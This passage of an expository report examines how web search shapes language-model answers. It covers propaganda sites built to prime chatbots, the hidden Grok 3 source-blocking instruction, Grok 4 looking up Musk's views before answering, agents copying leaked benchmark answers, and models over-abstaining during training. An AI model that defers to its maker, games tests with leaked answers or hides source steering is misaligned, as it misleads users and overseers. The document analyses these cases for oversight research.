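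Yang, Zeng and Li therefore trained models to search past the repeated claim to the original evidence. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of such searches. Then they used reinforcement learning with a bonus for reaching that evidence, whatever the final answer, and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. Abstaining on an answerable question earned zero, so, as in the earlier grading example, a model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ).

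Standard GRPO would have removed that threshold. Suppose one of five attempts abstains and four are wrong. With λ = 0.1, the average reward is −0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. With λ = 1, the average is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives the same advantages, so the size of the penalty has no effect in such a group. When the researchers trained this way with λ = 0.1, which should discourage only guesses with less than a one-in-eleven chance of being right, the model soon abstained on 61–79% of questions it could have answered. They fixed this by no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

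After the full training, models gave the false answer on 29–31% of the questions when there were eight copies, 30 to 44 percentage points less than seven published search agents built on the same 7B model. This is a far larger improvement than Yang, Song and colleagues got from any of their training methods, though the tests differ, and here the true evidence was still available. The trained models reached that evidence only 26–27% of the time, so much of the improvement probably comes from abstaining when they could not confirm an answer. Abstaining protects the user from the false claim but leaves the question unanswered.

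## Who controls what the model reads?

Several parties share control over what a model that uses search reads. A publisher writes a page and decides whether crawlers, the programs that copy pages for an index, may fetch it. A search company owns the index and ranks its contents. The company that runs the chatbot picks the index, writes the system prompt and can limit searches to certain sites. Governments can pressure all of them.

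When a model answers from memory, its developer mainly controls what it draws on, because the developer chose the training text. Search gives some of that control to publishers and index owners, and changes to what they provide affect the model's answers much sooner than changes to the training text would.

### The chain from page to answer

Take a page that wrongly gives Einstein's birth year as 1878. It changes an answer only if a crawler fetches it, the index returns it for the query, the chatbot company allows the site and the model repeats the error. The chance of a false answer is therefore

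P(fetched) × P(returned) × P(allowed) × P(repeated),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values:

- if many correct pages compete with it, the chance might be 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.6 = 2.7%
- if it is almost the only page on its subject, the chance might be 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 48.6%
- if the company blocks the site, the third factor is 0, and so is the result.

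The index owner and the chatbot company can each keep the model from reading a page. The publisher can only make its page more likely to be read, most easily on subjects that few others write about.

| Who decides | What they decide | How soon a change can affect answers | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | What the page says | After the next crawl, often within days | The page, if the answer links to it |
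| Publisher | Which crawlers may fetch it | After the next crawl | The site's public crawler file |
| Index owner | Which pages to hold and how to rank them | Almost at once | Some results, but not the ranking rules |
| Chatbot company | Allowed and blocked sites | Almost at once | Usually nothing |
| Chatbot company | The system prompt | Almost at once | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Developer | The training text | After further training, often months later | Usually very little |

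The delay in the last row slows corrections as well as errors. Users also see little of this route because sources and citations vanish once text becomes training data, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* points out.

### Pages written for chatbots

Some publishers now seem to write for models more than for people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a website, supposedly run by a US think tank, that published a hundred "reports" in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The reports had no bylines and totaled more than half a million words. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. *The Guardian* called the site an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The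 volume shows that the site was meant for chatbots, but not that it changed any chatbot's answers.

Businesses do something similar for brands under the name generative engine optimisation. They publish new pages for models to find, or edit existing ones on sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, worry that governments could use the same skills. Generative engine optimisation mostly raises the second factor in the formula above, the chance that the index returns the page.

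Demos also tested how models treat a source of this kind. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes the experiment. The source was the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, founded it in 2021, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. They turned these into prompts in English, German and French for models from five companies. All five models cited the foundation favourably, and the responses divided as follows:

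- 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate
- 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned source
- 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

These rates are high for such lurid claims, but the prompts made high rates likely. Each prompt repeated a story that the foundation had promoted and that few reliable outlets would have covered, which is close to the second case in the calculation. The models also differed from the chatbots most people use. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a model it has since retired, through the developer interface and not ChatGPT. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. The figures are therefore better evidence about small models with few safeguards than about the leading chatbots.

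In an earlier study that did cover public chatbots, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), another British think tank, asked four of them about the war in Ukraine. Almost one in five answers linked to Russian state sources, according to *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025). ISD reports that such sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 for German and French, which had the lowest rates. A link is weaker evidence than a repeated falsehood, because an answer can link to a page to dispute it.

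Chatbot companies could remove these sources by blocking their sites, but some apparently don't. Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. In *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, Poukhli (2026) reports for Euronews that three of them produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider names three chatbots in its headline, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). The user had asked for those outlets by name, so the test involved no deception and shows only that a legal ban does not by itself keep an outlet out of a model's context.

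### What changed when chatbots began to search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots with questions based on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of responses repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share with no answer fell from 31% to zero. Many chatbots gained web search during that period.

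NewsGuard links the two changes. The older chatbots often said that their training data stopped too early, or declined to discuss a sensitive subject. The newer ones searched, found unreliable pages and treated them as credible. This explanation is plausible because models often adopt false search results in laboratory tests.

NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) makes the size of the rise less certain. It covers July 2025, one month before the later audit:

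| Response | August 2024 (%) | July 2025 (%) | August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| Gave no answer | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 75 | 65 |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26 | 21 | 35 |

The August figures for debunking are the remainder after subtracting the other two figures, and the last row excludes non-answers. July's audit covered 11 chatbots and August's covered 10.

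Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while false claims rose by 17 points and debunking by 14. On that comparison, search replaced non-answers with false claims slightly more often than with debunking. In July 2025, however, false claims were only two points higher than in August 2024, debunking was 24 points higher, and the answers given were more reliable than they had been. Ten chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a month, so NewsGuard's choice of claims probably accounts for much of the difference between July and August. The fall in non-answers is better supported because it appears in both months of 2025.

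Search also can't explain every chatbot's result. Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero in 2024 to 46% in August 2025, according to Euronews (2025), but it was already a search product in 2024. Mistral's rate stayed at 37%. To isolate the effect of search, NewsGuard would have had to ask each model the same questions with search on and off.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which can also return propaganda. In July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared the two. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) sets out the method:

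1. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025.
2. The researchers wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.
3. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three display above their links.
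4. NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI summary rejected the premise of the monastery question. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often, although Google's did much better than Bing's.

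The comparison favored search engines by passing any that returned a single accurate link, even if a reader would have clicked on a false one first. But the search engine average includes Yandex, a Russian company, so it may be worse than the average for the search engines most Americans use.

The chatbots' advantage probably came from how they weighed what they found, since they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely the same rate as the search engines linked to them. For instance, when asked how many people had signed a petition for the Taiwanese president's resignation, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Claude was a partial exception, because state-aligned sources appeared more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. The sources may have misled it, or they may be most common on subjects where good sources are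 scarce.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that some "failed" responses still contained useful context. NPR gives an example of how little such context can help. Meta AI wrongly told the user that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its response that it had found no official confirmation.

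These results are better than those from Demos, probably in part because of the choice of stories. NewsGuard had researched and fact-checked every story in the NPR test, and the stories had spread widely enough for others to write about them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are few. Lawfare argues that state outlets often publish false pages mainly to get their claims into AI models. Wack's finding suggests that publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects would help, whatever the intent behind the false ones.

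The companies' replies also show that they can change answers quickly. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google had already updated some of its responses. Such fixes may not work for later false stories.

### Who lets the crawlers in

Publishers use a public file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy. A crawler can ignore the file, so some sites also use software that blocks crawlers. OpenAI and several other companies run separate crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can refuse one and accept the other. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that lets a site charge for each crawl.

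Publishers block crawlers to protect their income, but this can change the mix of text that remains. *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*, by the US public affairs firm Dewey Square Group, examines how 153 American news and political sites treated 27 AI crawlers. It reports that centre-left sites and sites rated highly for factual accuracy blocked the most, while conservative, far-right and low-accuracy sites blocked far less. The study counts permissions for crawlers that collect training text and does not measure how models behave as a result.

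Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tried to link the blocking of newspapers to models' answers. During Japan's election campaign in February 2026, they collected 36,300 responses from five models with web search, asking them to recommend one of eleven parties to invented voters. Each voter had a sex, a region and usually one policy view. Left-leaning views made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. When a voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance of that recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, although two other parties took an equally left-wing position.

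They trace this to what the models could read. The party runs an open website with its own newspaper, *Akahata*, whose pages look like those of a commercial news site, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI crawlers. The models often labelled party pages as news. If this explanation is right, newspapers that block crawlers may be giving the parties more influence.

The study's other results fit this explanation only in part. Party websites were the leading type of source in 42.2% of GPT-5 Mini's responses, and national newspapers in 12.9%. For the web-only version of Grok 4.1 Fast, newspapers led in 48.0%. If reading the party's site caused the recommendations, GPT-5 Mini should have recommended the Communists more readily than Grok did. But opposition to the amendment raised GPT-5 Mini's rate of recommending them by 66 points and Grok's by 97. Grok also cited the newspapers often,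 so they had not kept every model away from their reporting.

After the election, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four of the models, with search on and off. Without search, the effect of left-leaning views was much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about the same or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. Search therefore seems to have contributed to the effect in the first two models, while in the other two the tendency was already in the weights. Text from the party's open website may also have been in the training data, but the experiment can't show whether it was.

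They also ran a cleaner test of the effect of a developer adding a source. They compared two versions of Grok that used the same underlying model, only one of which could search posts on the social network X. Access to X lowered the Communist Party's share of recommendations by 1.0 point and the ruling Liberal Democrats' by 1.4 points, and raised the share of Reiwa, a small left-wing party, by 1.9 points. These shifts are small compared with those that the voters' own views produced.

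Developers can also license text that is behind a barrier. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp, among others. *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI in 2023, licensed its journalism to Amazon in 2025. Licensing pays for reporting that models might otherwise no longer be able to read. It also favours large publishers, since a developer has less reason to negotiate with a local newspaper.

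Publishers can't fully control how AI products use their articles by blocking crawlers or licensing content. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes an experiment in which Columbia University's Tow Center asked eight AI search products to identify 200 news articles from 20 publishers. Several products identified articles from sites that had blocked their crawlers, and some linked to copies on other sites instead of the originals. The products also didn't reliably cite licensed publishers correctly.

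### Language and the training text

A government that controls its country's press can influence both the training text and the index, since the same articles may end up in both. NPR describes a study published in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom, and they think the Chinese government's control of the media has given it some influence over what models write in Chinese.

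NewsGuard found a similar gap in accuracy when it audited ten chatbots in seven languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). More than half of the Russian responses and more than half of the Chinese ones repeated a false claim or gave no answer. These figures combine two kinds of failure, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated propaganda. But they suggest that the favourable result from the English-only NPR test may not hold in other languages.

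Publishers of accurate information can also influence models through training data. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. The articles would still help when a search returns only false pages, if the model gives its own knowledge enough weight.

### Who owns the index

Building an index of the whole web is expensive, and few companies outside China have one, among them Google, Microsoft, Yandex and Brave. A developer without an index has to buy results from a company that has one, and then depends on that company's prices, terms and ranking.

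In May 2025, Microsoft announced that on 11 August it would stop selling raw Bing search results, which many smaller search engines and AI products had used for years. Most customers had about three months to find a replacement. Microsoft pointed them to a product that feeds Bing results to a language model on its own cloud. That product returns the model's answer with links but not the raw text the model read, so developers lost some ability to check which results the model had ignored.

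Google has even more power because it also crawls the web for its own AI products. In 2025, it used the same crawler for its AI summaries and its ordinary search results. A publisher that blocked the crawler would disappear from both, and few could accept that. Publishers had much less to lose by refusing a developer such as OpenAI.

In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. To weaken that monopoly, he ordered Google in September 2025 to share some index data, and some data about how people use its results, with qualified competitors, which he recognised could include AI companies. The index data shows which pages Google holds and when it crawled them, but leaves out Google's measures of their quality and popularity. A competitor would still have to fetch the pages and build its own ranking. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone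 the data sharing during the appeal.

A group of European universities and computing centres runs the Open Web Index, which the EU helped to fund. They crawl the web and release the index itself, so that others can build search engines with their own rankings without crawling the web again. They opened it to pilot users in June 2025. An open index would also let outsiders see which pages were available. But the group must keep updating it as the web changes, and they have to respect the same crawler blocks as everyone else.

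Even with several indexes to choose from, models may read much the same pages. For *AI and Elections*, States United, a US group that works on elections, collected 3,481 links from AI answers to voters' questions. Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of them. ChatGPT mentioned a state's election website in only 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia is usually accurate, but a state's own site is the better authority on where and when to vote. Relying on Wikipedia also lets the volunteers who edit a few of its pages affect many answers.

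### What the chatbot company decides

A chatbot company can override the index by listing the sites that its model may use. Some developers let their customers do this too, so a hospital could limit a model to medical journals. Pew Research Center describes a chatbot from NewsGuard that uses only sources the company has rated as reliable and shares revenue with the publishers. This keeps out the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but it lets NewsGuard decide which outlets the chatbot can use. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells the ratings and publishes the audits that suggest a need for them.

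People may disagree about which sources are good. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). So more than half of the answers must have failed without a factual error, and those verdicts depend more on what Forum AI considers fair and well sourced.

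The system prompt is a less visible way to choose sources. In February 2025, users of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. That line was enough to keep the model from using pages that were still on the web and in the index, and users discovered it only because they could get the model to show its instructions.

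Shortly after Grok 4's release in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The log showed that the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk in the system prompt, but did find one to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

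xAI gave an explanation a few days later. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Since it also had the information that xAI had made it, it searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt so that answers should come from the model's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

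This account fits what Willison found, although outsiders could not check how xAI had trained the model. If it is right, nobody chose Musk's posts as a source; training had left the model with a tendency to defer to its maker, and the search tool let it look up what Musk had posted. A model without search could have had the same tendency, but users would have had no search log to show it.

Musk's company xAI also publishes its own source, Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Grok largely writes. It launched in October 2025, and other companies' chatbots soon began to cite it. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions, on subjects including Iran's political institutions and a British historian. The model did not cite it when asked about some widely reported falsehoods. OpenAI replied that its search draws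 on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints. The sample was too small to show how common such citations are, but it fits a familiar pattern in which chatbots most readily cite a new source on subjects that few others cover.

One developer's choices can reach users of another developer's model through Grokipedia. If xAI changes how Grok writes about a subject, the encyclopaedia may change, and ChatGPT may then repeat the new version with a link. The user can see that the page comes from Grokipedia, but not which instructions or training produced it.

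In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud, according to The New Republic. Such a policy could cover the instruction in Grok 3, which someone wrote without disclosing it. It would be much harder to apply to Grok 4's searches for Musk's views, because by xAI's account the company had no such objective.

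## What can overseers check when the facts lie outside the model?

An overseer, such as a developer's tester, an outside auditor or a regulator, can read a page in an index and ask its owner to correct or delete it. Facts stored in a model's weights are much harder to inspect or change. But a model that relies on an index can give different answers when the index changes, so an overseer who examines only the model misses part of what determines its behaviour.

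### Could an index hold a model's beliefs?

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

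They don't count every reference book as part of someone's memory. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

- constant use: he rarely acts without checking it when it might be relevant
- ready access: he can get the information easily
- automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads there without further thought
- past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

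Whether a language model has beliefs at all is a separate question. The conditions are still useful for comparing an index with a memory.

Search-R1 searched on every question in the test by Lin and colleagues, so it meets the condition of constant use. A more selective model such as CARL meets it mainly for questions it can't answer from its weights. Access is easy while search works, but unlike Otto, who carries his notebook with him, the model depends on the owner of an index, who can change the ranking or stop selling results.

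Models often endorse external information, but not automatically. In experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, models often gave up a right answer for a plausible false one, sometimes after noting the conflict in their reasoning. They usually rejected an answer of the wrong kind, such as a number in place of a name. Those rejections alone wouldn't disqualify an index, because Otto would presumably also hesitate if his notebook gave a colour where he expected an address.

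Of the conditions, a web index most clearly fails past endorsement, because strangers wrote the pages and the model never accepted them beforehand. LMLM comes closer because the facts in its database come from its own pretraining text. But another model selected those facts, and the training loss excluded the values the database returned.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. If models don't have to meet this condition, a false page planted yesterday could count as one of a model's beliefs, provided that the model reliably finds and repeats it. But hardly anything on the web could count if they do.

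In their survey of model memory, Zhang and colleagues use a looser definition that doesn't mention endorsement. They count an outside store as memory if it persists, the model can look things up in it, and what it returns has a reproducible effect on the output. A fixed copy of Wikipedia meets this definition, while a live web index may change too often to have reproducible effects. This definition suits oversight better because a tester mainly needs to know whether changing the store would change the answers, in which case the store is part of the system that needs testing.

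### Reading, correcting and deleting facts

When a model with an index gives a wrong answer, an investigator can look for the cause in its retrieval log, which records the model's queries and the text it got back. An ordinary model leaves no comparable record. Feldman and colleagues used retrieval logs to trace most of Co-LMLM's errors on obscure facts to its store.

An index also makes it easier to delete facts, which matters when someone can legally require a company to erase their data. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. The task is to make a model forget some of the authors without harming the rest of its knowledge. The researchers deleted the database entries for 5% of the data and did not change the model's weights.

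TOFU compares a model after deletion with one that never trained on the deleted material. Forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two (p > 0.05). LMLM passed with no loss of general ability, and Feldman and colleagues later got the same result with Co-LMLM. NPO, a leading method that retrains the weights to suppress facts, lost some general ability.

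TOFU is a fairly easy case, since nothing else in the database is likely to mention an invented author. It also gives one result for the whole set of deleted facts, which could hide a few that survived. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, therefore checked facts one at a time. They used the 382-million-parameter LMLM and asked each question under three conditions:

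1. with the database intact
2. with the fact deleted and lookups still on
3. with the fact deleted and lookups off.

If the model answers correctly with lookups off, the answer must come from its weights. If it answers correctly only with lookups on, something else in the database helped it. The deletions also covered the same fact under other names, such as "POTUS" for the US president.

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 trials, or about 13 times. With lookups on, the result depended on what else was in the database. Raeesi and Roed tested LMLM's own database and four kinds of small database that they built themselves:

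| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion, lookups on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM's own | about 46 | 0.7 |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Related facts with the same answer added | about 33 | 13.6 |

The last row shows how a deleted fact can survive. After the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry still gave the seat of the US government as Washington, D.C., and the model answered "Washington, D.C." Deleting the fact completely would mean deleting every entry that reveals the answer. The model may have answered some of the other deleted facts correctly by luck, because the software returned the nearest remaining entry even when it was a poor match.

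The 0.11% probably understates how much the weights still store. When Zhao and colleagues switched the database off, an LMLM of the same size still completed 38.5% of the factual sentences in T-REx. Those sentences are easier, since they contain more clues and the scoring accepts the right word anywhere in the first five. But the way the audit switched lookups off may also have lowered its figure. Its software made the model more likely to start a lookup, and in one leak that Raeesi and Roed describe, the lookup returned "unknown" before the model answered. A model that has just read "unknown" may not give a fact that it could otherwise recall. Feldman and colleagues instead prevented Co-LMLM from starting a lookup, which is a better test of stored knowledge. The audit shows that LMLM rarely gives a deleted answer in this setup, but the fact may still be in its weights.

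Deleting a page would work less well for an ordinary model with a search tool. Search-R1 could answer 27.6% of the test questions from its own knowledge, which would remain after the page was deleted. On the open web, other sites may also have copies of the page.

### One model with many possible behaviours

The same audit shows a problem for safety testing. Deleting entries cut LMLM's accuracy from about 46% to less than 1% without changing its weights. The researchers intended that change, but anyone who can edit an index can make other changes just as quickly, and inspecting the weights would not reveal them.

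A safety test covers a model together with its index as it was at the time of the test. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions in March and finds no dangerous advice. In June the weights are the same, but a site with wrong dosages now ranks near the top of the index. The March result is still true of the March system, but it is weak evidence about the answers that users get in June.

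Tools that examine a model's internals have the same limit. They may show how a model processes a page that a researcher supplies, but not which pages a search will return next month or what those pages will contain, because that information is in the search index rather than the model.

### Does a citation show where an answer came from?

A citation is the easiest record for a user to check, but it can be correct even if the cited document wasn't the source of the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. If a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory and then cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

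The user in this example isn't harmed, but an overseer could draw the wrong conclusion. If a model has memorised a false fact and cites a page that repeats it, correcting the page may not correct the answer.

To detect unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues added words from a model's answer to a document it had not cited, then checked whether the citation moved there. They concluded that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and applied it to Search-R1:

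1. The model answers a question from five passages and gives one citation per sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case, the original Qwen2.5 model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

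The control measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the added words. In the main version of the test this is zero, because the researchers chose passages that the model had not cited for that sentence. In another version, they altered passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model kept citing these 79–90% of the time, mostly because of how the researchers chose them. Wallat and colleagues had no control, so their 57% is less reliable.

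Khan and Bhuyan compared the original model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of tested sentences whose citation moved:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
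| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In the first three sets, which use Wikipedia passages, the original model's citation moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight. Search training made no clear difference, except that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so smaller effects are possible. The lack of a clear difference makes sense, because an outcome-only reward doesn't reward a model for citing the right passage.

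These rates can miss unfaithful citations, because a model could answer from memory and cite the same suitable page both times. They may also count some faithful citations as unfaithful. The altered cartoon summary still contained words from the answer, so a model that cited it might have been following the instruction to use the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it happened. They also gave the agents fixed passages, so the results may differ when agents do their own searching.

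van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed its preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. If C is that preference with the supporting sentence, U with the unrelated one and P after the swap, then

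score = (P − U) / (C − U).

A score of 1 means the swapped values were enough to restore the citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

Citation depended heavily on early layers that responded when a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document, though no single part of the model controlled it. The model's internal state at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the decision to cite can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer. But the unrelated sentences concerned other subjects, so a matching name was enough to distinguish relevant sentences from unrelated ones. A harder test would use a sentence that mentions Uganda without naming its capital, to see whether the model still cites it.

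*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates research reports by 14 models for working links, relevant sources and factual accuracy. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three and got worse as the models searched more. An overseer who checks only that links open and look relevant would miss the factual errors.

### When a model finds the test online

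Most tests depend on the model not having seen the answers. Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data, but a model with web search can find them during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* by checking whether the sources used by three Perplexity search agents included copies of the test on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

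The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions by experts, and for about 1% of those in SimpleQA. In one case, an agent calculated a wrong answer, found the official one and gave that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam is

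0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points.

Blocking one site may not remove every copy of the questions. When the researchers limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on both sets were also lower than with an unrestricted search. Later pages may have copied or discussed the questions, although some may just have contained useful information.

The problem is larger for old tests that many sites have copied. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on medical exam questions. On MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams, it retrieved both question and answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24.3%, and got about 94.9% of those right. Search raised its score on the whole set from 72.5% to 87.3%. If it would otherwise have answered the leaked questions at its rate without search, copying explains

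0.243 × (94.9 − 72.5) ≈ 5.4 points

of the gain, or more than a third. This is a rough estimate, since the leaked questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the agent's score on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam was inflated by up to 4%. That figure seems to compare scores on different sets of questions, 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where no suspicious site appeared in the search results. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so direct copying can have added at most two points.

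A leak doesn't always change a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it. The bigger problem is that a tester can't tell whether the agent reasoned its way to an answer or copied it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Some researchers hope to make models safer by never teaching them dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretraining one on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

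The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects. They scored at about chance on questions about the filtered subject that did not list answer options. These questions were harmless stand-ins, so they measured related knowledge, not the ability to cause harm.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training, which the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They also tested Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. By the recovery test used for forgotten biographies, Circuit Breaking had only made the knowledge hard to use, while filtering had largely kept the models from storing it.

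Filtering did not stop the models from using the same information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well on these questions when the relevant abstract was in the context. Cohen and colleagues' knowledgeless models later showed the same pattern.

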